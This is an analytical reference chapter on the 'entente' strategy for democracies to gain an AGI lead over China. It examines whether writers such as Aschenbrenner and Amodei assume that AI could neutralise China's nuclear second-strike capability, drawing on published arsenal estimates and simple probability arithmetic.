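# The democratic entente strategy for AGI and its assumption about nuclear weapons

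## The strategy, the nuclear problem it meets, and how the texts are read here

The entente strategy is a plan for a coalition of democracies to build very capable artificial intelligence (AI) before China does, turn the lead into military superiority, and offer other states a share of the benefits in return for their support. But China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and it could probably fire some of them at American cities even after losing most of the rest. However good its drones and cyber weapons become, the coalition can hardly dictate terms to a government that can still destroy Los Angeles. Writers on the strategy disagree widely about whether AI will remove that threat.

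### The strategy and its main texts

In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the plan, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, both call it the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". In the outline by Amodei that Tegmark quotes, the coalition first gains a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It then uses "robust military superiority" as a stick and, as a carrot, offers access to the benefits of AI to countries that back its effort to promote democracy. Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the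 adversaries become isolated, until they do better by taking the same bargain than by fighting "a superior foe".

The plan is still current. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder, 2026) describes his June 2026 policy essay as treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

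Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run in millions of copies, which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A lead is the number of months or years by which one side's best systems are ahead of the other's. A side has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is so great that it could impose its will on all rivals.

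These are the main texts for and against the strategy, by date:

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, *Situational Awareness*
- July 2024: Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, *Chips for Peace*; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*; Tegmark, *The Hopium Wars*
- Winter 2024–25: Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, two AI governance researchers, *The Manhattan Trap*
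- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*
- January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*
- May 2026: Anthropic, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*
- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*

### Second strikes and mutual vulnerability

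A nuclear deterrent consists of nuclear weapons, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them, and the command system through which a leader orders their use. It works if a potential attacker expects unacceptable retaliation even if it strikes first. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike has a second-strike capability.

A counterforce strike is an attempt to take that capability away by attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons, instead of its cities, and destroying them before anyone can launch them. Accurate conventional missiles can destroy launchers too, so the attacker need not use nuclear weapons. The attacker could also disable the arsenal, for instance by breaking into the command network so that launch orders never arrive, or shoot the missiles down after launch. This reference uses "nuclear override" to mean that any of these methods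 has made a rival's arsenal useless.

When two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can start a nuclear war without risking its own destruction. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability. It does not require arsenals of equal size. A state with 600 warheads can deter a state with 3,700 if enough of the 600 would survive a first strike, and a few may be enough because one warhead can destroy the centre of a city.

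Whether a nuclear weapon survives an attack depends mostly on whether the attacker can find it. A missile silo is a strong concrete shaft in the ground, but it doesn't move and satellites photograph it, so the attacker knows years in advance where to aim. A road-mobile launcher is a large truck that can leave its base, park in a tunnel and move again, so the attacker has to know where it is at the moment of the strike. A submarine on patrol is even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and light and the search area may cover a large part of an ocean. Mobile launchers and submarines therefore matter most to a second strike. AI is relevant because picking out a truck or a submarine from large amounts of sensor data seems like a problem that much better AI might solve.

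### The arsenals in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives these estimates for January 2026. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent. The stockpile includes every usable warhead. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

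| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 | none |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Warheads for submarine missiles | 1,895 | 928 | 72 |

Russia deserves more attention from writers on the entente strategy, who mostly discuss China. A decisive strategic advantage is by definition an advantage over all rivals. Even if a coalition neutralised every Chinese warhead, it would still face a Russian arsenal seven times as large.

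For China in particular, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, also arrive at about 620 warheads. The agreement is no independent check, since the same researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, stand behind both estimates. Their table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* lists the arsenal missile by missile. Adding up its lines by type of base gives this split:

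| Where the weapons are based | Launchers | Warheads | Range in km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 343 | 221 | 12,000–13,000 |
| Road-mobile launchers, intercontinental | 132 | 188 | 11,200–12,000 |
| Road-mobile launchers, regional (the DF-26 missile) | 300 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Submarines | 72 | 72 | over 9,000 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | over 3,100 |
| Warheads for missiles not yet in service | – | 19 | – |

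The silo figure is the least certain part of the estimate. It includes 150 warheads for 320 new silos in the northern deserts, which Kristensen and colleagues added largely because they could not otherwise reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into over 100 of these silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, but they caution that China may have done it unobserved. This uncertainty burdens an attacker, who would need to aim a warhead at every silo that might hold a missile.

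Mobile launchers carry the largest share of China's warheads, 288, but 100 of these are on DF-26 missiles, which threaten Guam, India and American bases in Asia, not the American mainland. That leaves 188 intercontinental warheads on trucks. The submarine force is small, with about an eighth of the Chinese stockpile, compared with about half of the American one. But each Chinese submarine has twelve missile tubes, and the researchers estimate that each missile carries a warhead of about 425 kilotons, nearly thirty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Kristensen and Korda think that China now keeps a submarine on patrol nearly continuously. US officials have told them privately that it may carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed this.

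### How complete a strike would have to be

Some arithmetic shows how demanding a counterforce strike is. If the attacker destroys each of the 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles with probability *p*, independently of the others, then on average 132 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p* to the power of 132. With *p* at 95%, which would be extraordinary against hidden trucks, six or seven launchers survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is about 0.1%. At 99%, that chance rises to about 27%. For a 90% chance, the attacker needs *p* above 99.9%. These figures exclude submarines and silos, which the attacker would also have to destroy.

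The word "independently" matters a great deal, because one flaw in a communications system that all the launchers share could silence them together, and the attacker would then need one success instead of 132. Shared flaws can also help the defender, since a decoy that fools one of the attacker's sensors may fool them all. Claims about AI and nuclear weapons therefore depend largely on whether AI would offer a common point of failure or only improve *p*.

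Kristensen and colleagues judge that, with present methods, it is "impossible" for even a large nuclear adversary to keep China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China has launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. The American missile defence system is not intended to stop Chinese missiles either. But China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, and the researchers assume that any nuclear attack would follow a period of rising tension in which Chinese troops would have time to put the two together. A covert attack with AI-designed tools might come without that warning, while most of the arsenal was still in its peacetime state, which is weaker than the table suggests.

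China is working to shorten its reaction time. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the attack lands. Kristensen and Korda cite the Pentagon's estimate that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If that works, a counterforce strike has to find its targets and also reach them before China launches. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious than the Pentagon about the doctrine behind this. They think the new silos and satellites could equally serve to disperse forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without any formal change of posture.

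A partial or failed attempt would risk provoking a nuclear response. China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but according to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use them if someone attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon also thinks China could consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command system. An AI-assisted cyberattack on the command system would be such an attack.

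### Where China's arsenal is heading

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2022 it also projected about 1,500 by 2035, but it left that figure out of its next three annual reports. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a higher estimate from March 2025, when General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, expected China "at least to triple its stockpile by 2035", which would mean some 1,800 warheads.

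American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have a poor record. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's own count for 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues consider the Pentagon's projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 feasible, but they note that it seems to extend the 2019 to 2023 growth rate in a straight line, and that adding more than 1,000 warheads by 2035 would require new production of plutonium or enriched uranium. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

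When powerful AI arrives matters more to the entente strategy than the figure for 2035. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI is likely if the trends behind recent progress continue for only another year or two. If he is right, the coalition would begin its lead facing roughly the arsenal in the table above, with many of the new silos still empty. If powerful AI takes until the mid-2030s, the coalition may face two or three times as many warheads, at higher readiness.

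### Two questions for every passage

"Military superiority" can mean that a coalition could win any conventional war with China while China's nuclear deterrent remained intact. It can also mean an advantage so decisive that no deterrent would be effective. Authors often don't say which they mean, so the following chapters ask the same two questions about each passage.

The first is how far the author commits to nuclear override. The four grades are this reference's reading aid, and none of the authors uses them. The example sentences are invented.

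- Asserted: the author says that a leader in AI will, or probably will, be able to override a nuclear arsenal. "Within two years of reaching superintelligence, the coalition will be able to destroy every Chinese missile before launch."
- Raised as a possibility: the author says that it could happen, without calling it likely. "A large enough lead in AI might one day let its holder track every submarine at sea."
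- Implied: the author does not mention override, but what the author promises cannot happen without it. "Once the coalition is ahead, Beijing will have no choice but to accept whatever terms it sets."
- Absent: the promise can come true while the rival's deterrent stays intact. "The coalition should restrict chip exports so that its companies stay ahead in AI."

The third grade requires the most judgement. A workable test is to add "while China keeps its full second-strike capability" to the author's sentence. If the sentence then contradicts itself, the author has implied override; if it doesn't, override is absent. Some sentences remain ambiguous and can't be graded without their context. For example, "The coalition will be militarily superior" could refer to superiority in conventional war, which is compatible with a Chinese deterrent.

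The second question is whose arsenal the author thinks is in doubt. An author may expect the democracies to disarm China, or may fear that China would disarm them if it led in AI. "If Beijing gets there first, American submarines may no longer be safe" raises the possibility of override, but of the democracies' own weapons. The technical premise is much the same in both cases, since a method for finding submarines works on anyone's. But the policy that follows can be very different. Someone who worries only about American submarines has a reason to keep up with China or invest in quieter submarines, and need not believe that the coalition should ever try to disarm anyone.

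Disarming the coalition would also be a larger task than disarming China. China would have to neutralise the roughly 970 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count as deployed on American submarines, along with the British and French submarine forces. The coalition would have to neutralise 72 Chinese submarine warheads and a few hundred on trucks and in silos. An author who thinks China could disarm the coalition if it led in AI can hardly dismiss the possibility that the coalition could disarm China if it held that lead.

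## Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would probably enable its owner to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before the adversary could use it. He thinks this holds for whichever side gets there first, so it would benefit the democracies if they were first and endanger them if China was. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, names him as one of the few commentators to take up the question explicitly.

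Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he expected "some general or national security person" to read the essay and decide that it required action. Yet the core of the nuclear argument takes up only two short paragraphs, and most of its support comes from the steps before them.

### How a lead of a few years becomes decades of technology

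Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the automation of AI research. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day as his essay *Situational Awareness*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the political reaction would be, especially in China, once AI could replace remote workers. Aschenbrenner replied that it would depend on when governments realised how decisive superintelligence would be. He expects superintelligence to come quickly because companies would be able to run the equivalent of 100 million automated AI researchers. These might do ten years' worth of research in one year, and within a year or two they could produce AI far smarter than people. The new systems would then turn to other fields. *Situational Awareness* describes billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, all smarter than the best human scientists, inventing new technology day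 and night.

Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to solve robotics. Robots would then build factories that make more robots, which he calls an industrial explosion, and the leader in superintelligence would have more weapons as well as better ones. He suggests it could have millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that started with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, nuclear weapons and ICBMs a couple of years later, and stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that "many frictions" could slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage needs no "godlike advances".

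To show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is worth, Aschenbrenner turns to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and it had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times the defender's manpower to dislodge such a force, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. The ground war was over in 100 hours. He gives these losses:

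| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000–50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | over 3,000 |

The coalition also wounded or captured hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to moderate improvements in technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

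Aschenbrenner doesn't spell out the conversion between the two leads, but it is simple. If a century of progress takes ten years, each calendar year brings ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years then equals 20 to 30 years of technology, which is the Gulf War gap. A one-year lead would equal only ten years, though he says the century of progress would take "less than a decade", so the rate could be higher.

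A two-year lead becomes a 20-year gap in weapons only under two conditions. First, the leader needs time, because its weapons don't improve the day the acceleration begins. If the rival starts its own acceleration two years later, the gap reaches 20 years only at the end of those two years, and the rival can anticipate it. Second, the leader must be able to build and deploy new weapons about as fast as it invents them. A better submarine detector can't find submarines until it is in use. Aschenbrenner relies on the industrial explosion to meet this condition, so his argument requires robot factories as well as automated scientists.

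### The passage on nuclear deterrents

Aschenbrenner evidently saw that a victory over Iraq doesn't settle what would happen against a nuclear power, because he goes on to claim in a subheading that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The table sorts the claims under that subheading by how firmly he makes them.

| Claim | How firmly he makes it | What he offers in support |
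|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence gives enough of an advantage to destroy a nuclear deterrent pre-emptively | "it seems likely" | The methods in the next five rows |
| Better sensors and analysis find the quietest current submarines, and mobile launchers | "could" | Nothing further |
| Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones sabotage nuclear forces | "could" | Nothing further |
| Missile defence improves dramatically | "could" | Israel's defence against an Iranian missile attack |
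| Robot factories build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile | "could", if there is an industrial explosion | His earlier argument about robots building robots |
| Wholly new technologies, such as a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely | Conceivable; he leaves them out of the main argument | Nothing further |
| A lead of a couple of years means complete dominance | "would" | The Gulf War, and the methods above |
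| A lead of only months is decisive | "plausible", if AI improves very rapidly | The difference between human-level and superhuman AI |

On the scale this reference uses, Aschenbrenner asserts nuclear override. His phrase "it seems likely" puts the chance above one half, and by the next paragraph he has dropped that hedge and writes that it "would simply be no contest". He adds that a leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", which excludes a victory in which some of the rival's missiles get through and cause heavy casualties.

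Aschenbrenner gives little detail about the methods. He doesn't say what kind of sensor would find a submarine, or from how far away. The drones are supposed to get behind enemy lines, locate the nuclear forces, sabotage them and "decapitate" them, which means killing the leaders or cutting them off from their weapons. He doesn't explain how a mouse-sized drone would reach a submarine in mid-ocean, or how it would damage the hull. Speaking with Patel, he was more confident but no more specific. He described mosquito-sized drones that "take out the nuclear submarines", then the mobile launchers, then "the other nukes".

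IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that an attempt to jam every launch mechanism with miniature drones would probably not succeed completely, and dozens of warheads could remain. On missile defence, Aschenbrenner's figure of "thousands of interceptors" per missile may not be an exaggeration. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean ICBM would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, and that a modern missile that accelerates faster would take many times more. That many interceptors could not be built without something like the industrial explosion, so this method is only as plausible as the explosion itself.

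Aschenbrenner says only that each method on his list "could" work, yet he calls the overall result likely. That can be sound if the methods are independent alternatives. Four alternatives with a 30% chance each would give a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. But some of his methods are steps in the same attack. A drone can't sabotage a submarine that nobody has found, and the chance that both steps succeed is lower than the chance of either one. The methods also depend on superintelligence turning quickly into working hardware, so if that doesn't happen, they will tend to fail together.

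The methods work best together, because missile defence can intercept warheads from launchers that survive a first strike. As calculated earlier, a strike that destroys each of China's 132 intercontinental mobile launchers with 95% probability has a 0.1% chance of destroying all of them. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and defences stop each warhead with 95% probability, the chance that a given launcher lands a warhead falls to 5% of 5%, or one in 400, and the chance that none of the 132 does rises to about 72%. If defences stop each warhead with 99% probability, the chance that no warhead lands rises to about 94%.

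So a critic can't just show that no single method is perfect. But even the 72% case leaves a 28% chance of losing at least one city, before counting silos and submarines. That case also assumes that the defence works equally well against whatever the strike has missed. A nuclear power that expects the attack would try to make the defence less effective, for example by putting decoys on its missiles.

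Aschenbrenner's argument for override also applies only to forces that stand still while the leader advances. He says that sensors could find the quietest *current* submarines, and that *pre-superintelligence* militaries would be hopelessly outclassed. Elsewhere in the chapter, when he discusses the dangers of the technology, he imagines nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, with delivery systems that nobody can detect. He also expects new weapons and defences to upset deterrence "repeatedly". A rival that obtained its own superintelligence, even late, might therefore be able to restore its deterrent. If so, the leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted, or use it to stop the rival from catching up.

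### How long a lead he needs

Aschenbrenner says complete dominance would require "a couple years of lead". He also wants a lead of about two years for safety. A country that far ahead could pause for, say, six months during the transition to superintelligence to make sure that its systems do what people intend. A country only two months ahead would not have time to do this. He adds in a footnote that two years is a much bigger gap than it sounds, because AI already improves quickly and he expects it to improve much faster.

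Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss how much using the lead for safety would reduce the military advantage it gives. By the conversion above, a two-year lead equals 20 years of technology. If the leader uses six months of it for safety while the rival keeps going, the remaining 18 months equal about 15 years, which is less than the Gulf War gap. Either the leader needs a lead of more than two years, or it has to choose between safety and dominance, or a much shorter lead is enough for dominance.

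Aschenbrenner considers the last of these plausible, but the conversion can't support it. Three months at ten times the normal speed amount to two and a half years of progress, and equipment that is two and a half years newer doesn't give an army a Gulf War advantage. He relies instead on a very rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. A few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The first superhuman systems might be enough on their own, "perhaps" even before they are widely deployed. They could shut down opposing militaries by hacking, design new biological weapons, or direct small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and official, along with their families.

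Of these, only the hacking could itself disable a nuclear arsenal. The others are threats, and a government with working nuclear weapons can make threats in return. It can also authorise retaliation in advance in case its leaders are killed. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with the two researchers, discusses this and several other protections. For leads of a few months, then, the case for override depends almost entirely on cyberattack.

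Aschenbrenner uses his claim about a lead of months to reject an international treaty on AI. In a footnote, he compares two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of nuclear weapons each. Neither side could gain much by cheating, because the other could still retaliate even if the cheater rushed to build more, and a small country with a few bombs couldn't threaten to overpower them. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few would have everyone at its mercy. If a lead of mere months is "utterly decisive", he thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a country that cheated in secret could soon overpower all the others.

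Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that a lead of a few months would be decisive, and only in a rapid intelligence explosion, but he treats this almost as settled when he argues against treaties. If nuclear arsenals survived such a lead, a country that broke an AI treaty would gain economic and conventional military strength but still couldn't dictate terms to a nuclear power. That would resemble the 1980s more than a world without nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner has other reasons to doubt that a treaty would work, including the poor record of climate agreements, but his strategic argument depends on superintelligence being able to disarm a nuclear power.

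In another footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that everyone would be racing in a limited window before somebody pulled irreversibly ahead. Those behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before superintelligence gave the leader, for example, an impenetrable missile defence. In the main text, he says the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially.

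The footnote describes a period when the rival's nuclear weapons still work but may soon be useless. The rival has strong reason to act during that period, and could use those weapons to do so. The leader would depend on nuclear deterrence to survive it. Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence to protect American data centres against attack, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). The United States could consistently rely on deterrence until it can eliminate China's, but China would understand that sequence too. If Chinese leaders believed Aschenbrenner's account of what follows superintelligence, an American threat of retaliation might not restrain them, because they would lose their own ability to retaliate if they waited.

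Lawfare's article says Aschenbrenner's argument implies that if the leader got through the window, the first nuclear power to build AGI would soon be the only nuclear power, and it could demand tribute or annex territory. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use such a position to offer China and others a settlement. The article says he could be right about the technology but leaves the question open, because nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

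### Whether the Gulf War analogy carries over

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win despite losing a few tanks and a few hundred soldiers. Inflicting a hundred times the losses you take is an overwhelming victory in a conventional war, but an attack on a nuclear arsenal can succeed at the same rate and still end in disaster. China has about 480 warheads on silo-based missiles, road-mobile intercontinental missiles and submarines. If an American attack stopped 99% of them, about five would still land.

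The coalition also had room for mistakes. If its tank sights had failed in the first dust storm, it could have called off the ground war and tried something else. A counterforce strike allows only one attempt. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* summarises their view that the attacker must find every submarine at the same moment, with "zero margin for error". The attacker can't rehearse against the real target without starting the war, so even with superb technology it would have to judge, from simulations and exercises, that an untested system would work completely on the first day.

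The best defense of Aschenbrenner's claim is that a nuclear arsenal is military technology too, and is safe only as long as the attacker's technology has certain gaps. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives two reasons why a disarming strike is nearly impossible today. The attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and it lacks missiles precise and fast enough to destroy silos before the other side launches. An attacker decades ahead might have closed both gaps, possibly in ways the defender didn't know to guard against. Similarly, the Iraqi army dug in against the attack it expected, but digging in was little use against the weapons it faced.

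Aschenbrenner could add that the gap he has in mind is larger than 30 years. If superintelligence delivers a century of military progress in a decade, a leader several years ahead would be more like a modern air force facing the cavalry of 1914 than the coalition facing Iraq. It is hard to say with confidence what such a force could not do.

This reply shows that override is possible in principle, but not that it is likely after two years. In the Gulf War, a 20 to 30-year lead in sensors and precision weapons was used against tanks in open desert, where a success rate of 99% is more than enough. Whether the same lead would raise the success rate against hidden trucks and submarines to nearly 100% depends on physics and countermeasures, and can't be inferred from the Gulf War figures. Aschenbrenner needed a separate argument for the nuclear case, and apart from the Iranian missile attack he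 gives no real-world evidence for it. His comparison gives good support to the weaker claim that a lead of a few years could win a conventional war.

### What he has said since June 2024

Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel came out with the essay, so it shows how he put the claim in speech more than how he later developed it. He says that a couple of years "could mean" an advantage like that of the Gulf War, "including a decisive advantage that even preempts nukes". This is weaker than the essay's "it seems likely", but a moment later he describes the destruction of the submarines and launchers as though it were settled. Later in the conversation he predicts "crazy new WMDs [weapons of mass destruction] that completely undermine nuclear deterrence" and says a comfortable lead would make them much easier to deal with. Here he presents the failure of deterrence as a danger his own side will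 have to manage, whereas in the essay's nuclear passage he presents it chiefly as an advantage for the leader.

Since then Aschenbrenner has mostly been an investor. He founded a hedge fund named after the essay. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026, and in November he sent investors a 167-page letter. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* covers his views on chip makers, revenue and the Mona Lisa, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), an openly mocking account, quotes him as expecting "full-on superintelligence in 2028". By the same account, he expects robots to be building chip factories, data centres and more robots from that year on.

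He therefore still holds the premises of his 2024 argument, and he now attaches a date to them. It is unclear whether he still thinks it likely that superintelligence could destroy a nuclear deterrent. He also has money at stake in the early part of the argument, as Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets. The newspaper also reports that his wife is Amodei's chief of staff.

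His record as a forecaster gives some reason to take those early steps seriously. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* profile in which Stephen Witt credits him with foreseeing both the enormous spending on AI infrastructure and the emergence of AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Dubach checked the essay's dated predictions in May 2026 and found substantial support for most of those on technology and infrastructure, but the political ones had mostly failed or reversed. No coalition of democracies had formed to develop AGI, and the United States had loosened its chip export controls, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten.

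Aschenbrenner's successful forecasts concern computing power and what AI systems can do, which are the first steps in his argument. He made them by extending trends for which he had years of data. He had no comparable trend for finding submarines or sabotaging missiles, so his success with the earlier forecasts is weak evidence that he is right about disarming a nuclear power.

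## Amodei's entente of 2024 and what it leaves unsaid about nuclear weapons

Dario Amodei set out his plan for the entente in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay. He did not say what would happen to a rival's nuclear weapons, and he wrote nothing about warheads, deterrence or first strikes. The word "nuclear" appears only twice, both times in "nuclear power", one of his examples of a useful technology that regulation and politics have held back. He mentions Atoms for Peace, but as a model for sharing the benefits of AI. Whether his plan needs nuclear override therefore depends on how one reads a few general phrases, above all "robust military superiority".

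The essay's purpose partly explains this omission. Amodei wanted to describe what could go well if powerful AI arrives, and most of the essay is about medicine, mental health, poverty and work. The entente takes up two paragraphs in a section on peace and governance. He calls it his "current guess" and suggests that experts, including some in international relations, should write a better version of the whole essay.

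### The name and the RAND paper

"Entente" is French for "understanding", and historians use the word for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei writes in a footnote that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the strategy he describes.

Web searches two years later turn up no RAND paper with that title. RAND may have published it under another name or kept it private. *The Hopium Wars*, from the same month, also attributes the word to RAND but cites no paper, so Tegmark may have relied on Amodei's footnote. Without the paper, nobody outside RAND can check whether it answers the nuclear question.

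RAND researchers have since published ideas quite different from the entente, so it should not be called RAND's strategy either. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six model strategies and look for first steps that the United States would not regret under any of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, partly by preparing to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race to advanced AI.

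### Why Amodei wants democracies to lead

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost automatically. He doesn't expect the same for peace or freedom, because both sides in a conflict can use AI. He thinks it may even favour dictators, since it is likely to make surveillance and propaganda much better. He also cites past hopes that failed, such as American policymakers' belief that trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer.

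Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". He writes that repressive governments survive by keeping people from realising how many others have stopped believing in them. A government with powerful AI might be able to watch every conversation and prevent that realisation indefinitely. Past dictatorships have eventually fallen or softened, but one with powerful AI might not. If that is a serious possibility, it is reasonable to accept considerable risks to avoid it.

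How much risk depends on what else could go wrong. Tegmark calls the entente a suicide race because he expects people to lose control of AGI whoever builds it. In the comments on *The Hopium Wars*, one reader suggested that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger, and another put it as a formula:

P(permanent autocracy) = P(people keep control of AI) × P(permanent autocracy, given that they keep control)

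People who agree about what dictators would do with AI can still disagree completely about the entente. Suppose two people both put the last term at 60%. If one thinks people have an 80% chance of keeping control, the probability of permanent autocracy is 48%, and preventing it looks like the main task. If the other puts the chance of keeping control at 10%, the probability is 6%, and slowing down looks far more urgent than beating China.

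Amodei also thinks a lead would make AI safer. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, he said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, neither could risk slowing down. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought the United States could spend perhaps six months of a two-year lead on safety and still be ahead. He would prefer to get this lead by restricting China's access to chips, because that widens the gap without requiring American companies to go faster.

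None of these reasons requires nuclear override. A coalition could gain time for safety work, keep AI-powered repression from spreading and protect countries that have no nuclear weapons, even if China kept its full arsenal.

Amodei's argument about the danger of defeat also leaves out nuclear weapons. He wants democracies to lead partly so that authoritarians don't overpower them, and he later writes that democracies need to avoid being "conquered". Better AI might let China conquer Taiwan, but China could not conquer the United States without first dealing with the American nuclear arsenal. Either Amodei is thinking mainly of smaller democracies and of pressure short of conquest, or he assumes that AI could make America's deterrent fail.

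### What each part of the plan requires

Amodei says the coalition needs a clear advantage in AI, but he allows that it may be "just a temporary one". His expectations for science suggest how much a short lead could matter. He thinks powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace and close to the speedup Aschenbrenner expects for weapons.

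But Amodei makes this estimate only for biology and neuroscience, and he is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into a single year. Experiments and hardware take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the researchers are. That delay may not matter much over ten years, but it could use up most of a two-year lead if the coalition had to invent a new submarine detector, then build and deploy thousands of them at sea.

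He also says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and can be limited by missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, the slowness of the physical world, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Most of these limits would apply to tracking submarines across an ocean, but fewer might apply to breaking into a command network, since much of that work happens on computers. Amodei doesn't apply these limits to weapons, but they are a reason not to assume that he shared Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal.

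The carrot, a share in the benefits of AI, could be enormous. Amodei thinks these benefits might include the end of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan, and in his "dream scenario" poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. A government that refused them would have to justify that to its citizens. Amodei calls the offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, but that precedent is less encouraging. The programme appealed to countries that wanted American nuclear technology and mostly couldn't develop it alone. It didn't persuade the Soviet Union, which had its own, to stop competing. China has its own AI companies, so its position is more like the Soviet Union's, and this is why the plan depends so heavily on withholding chips.

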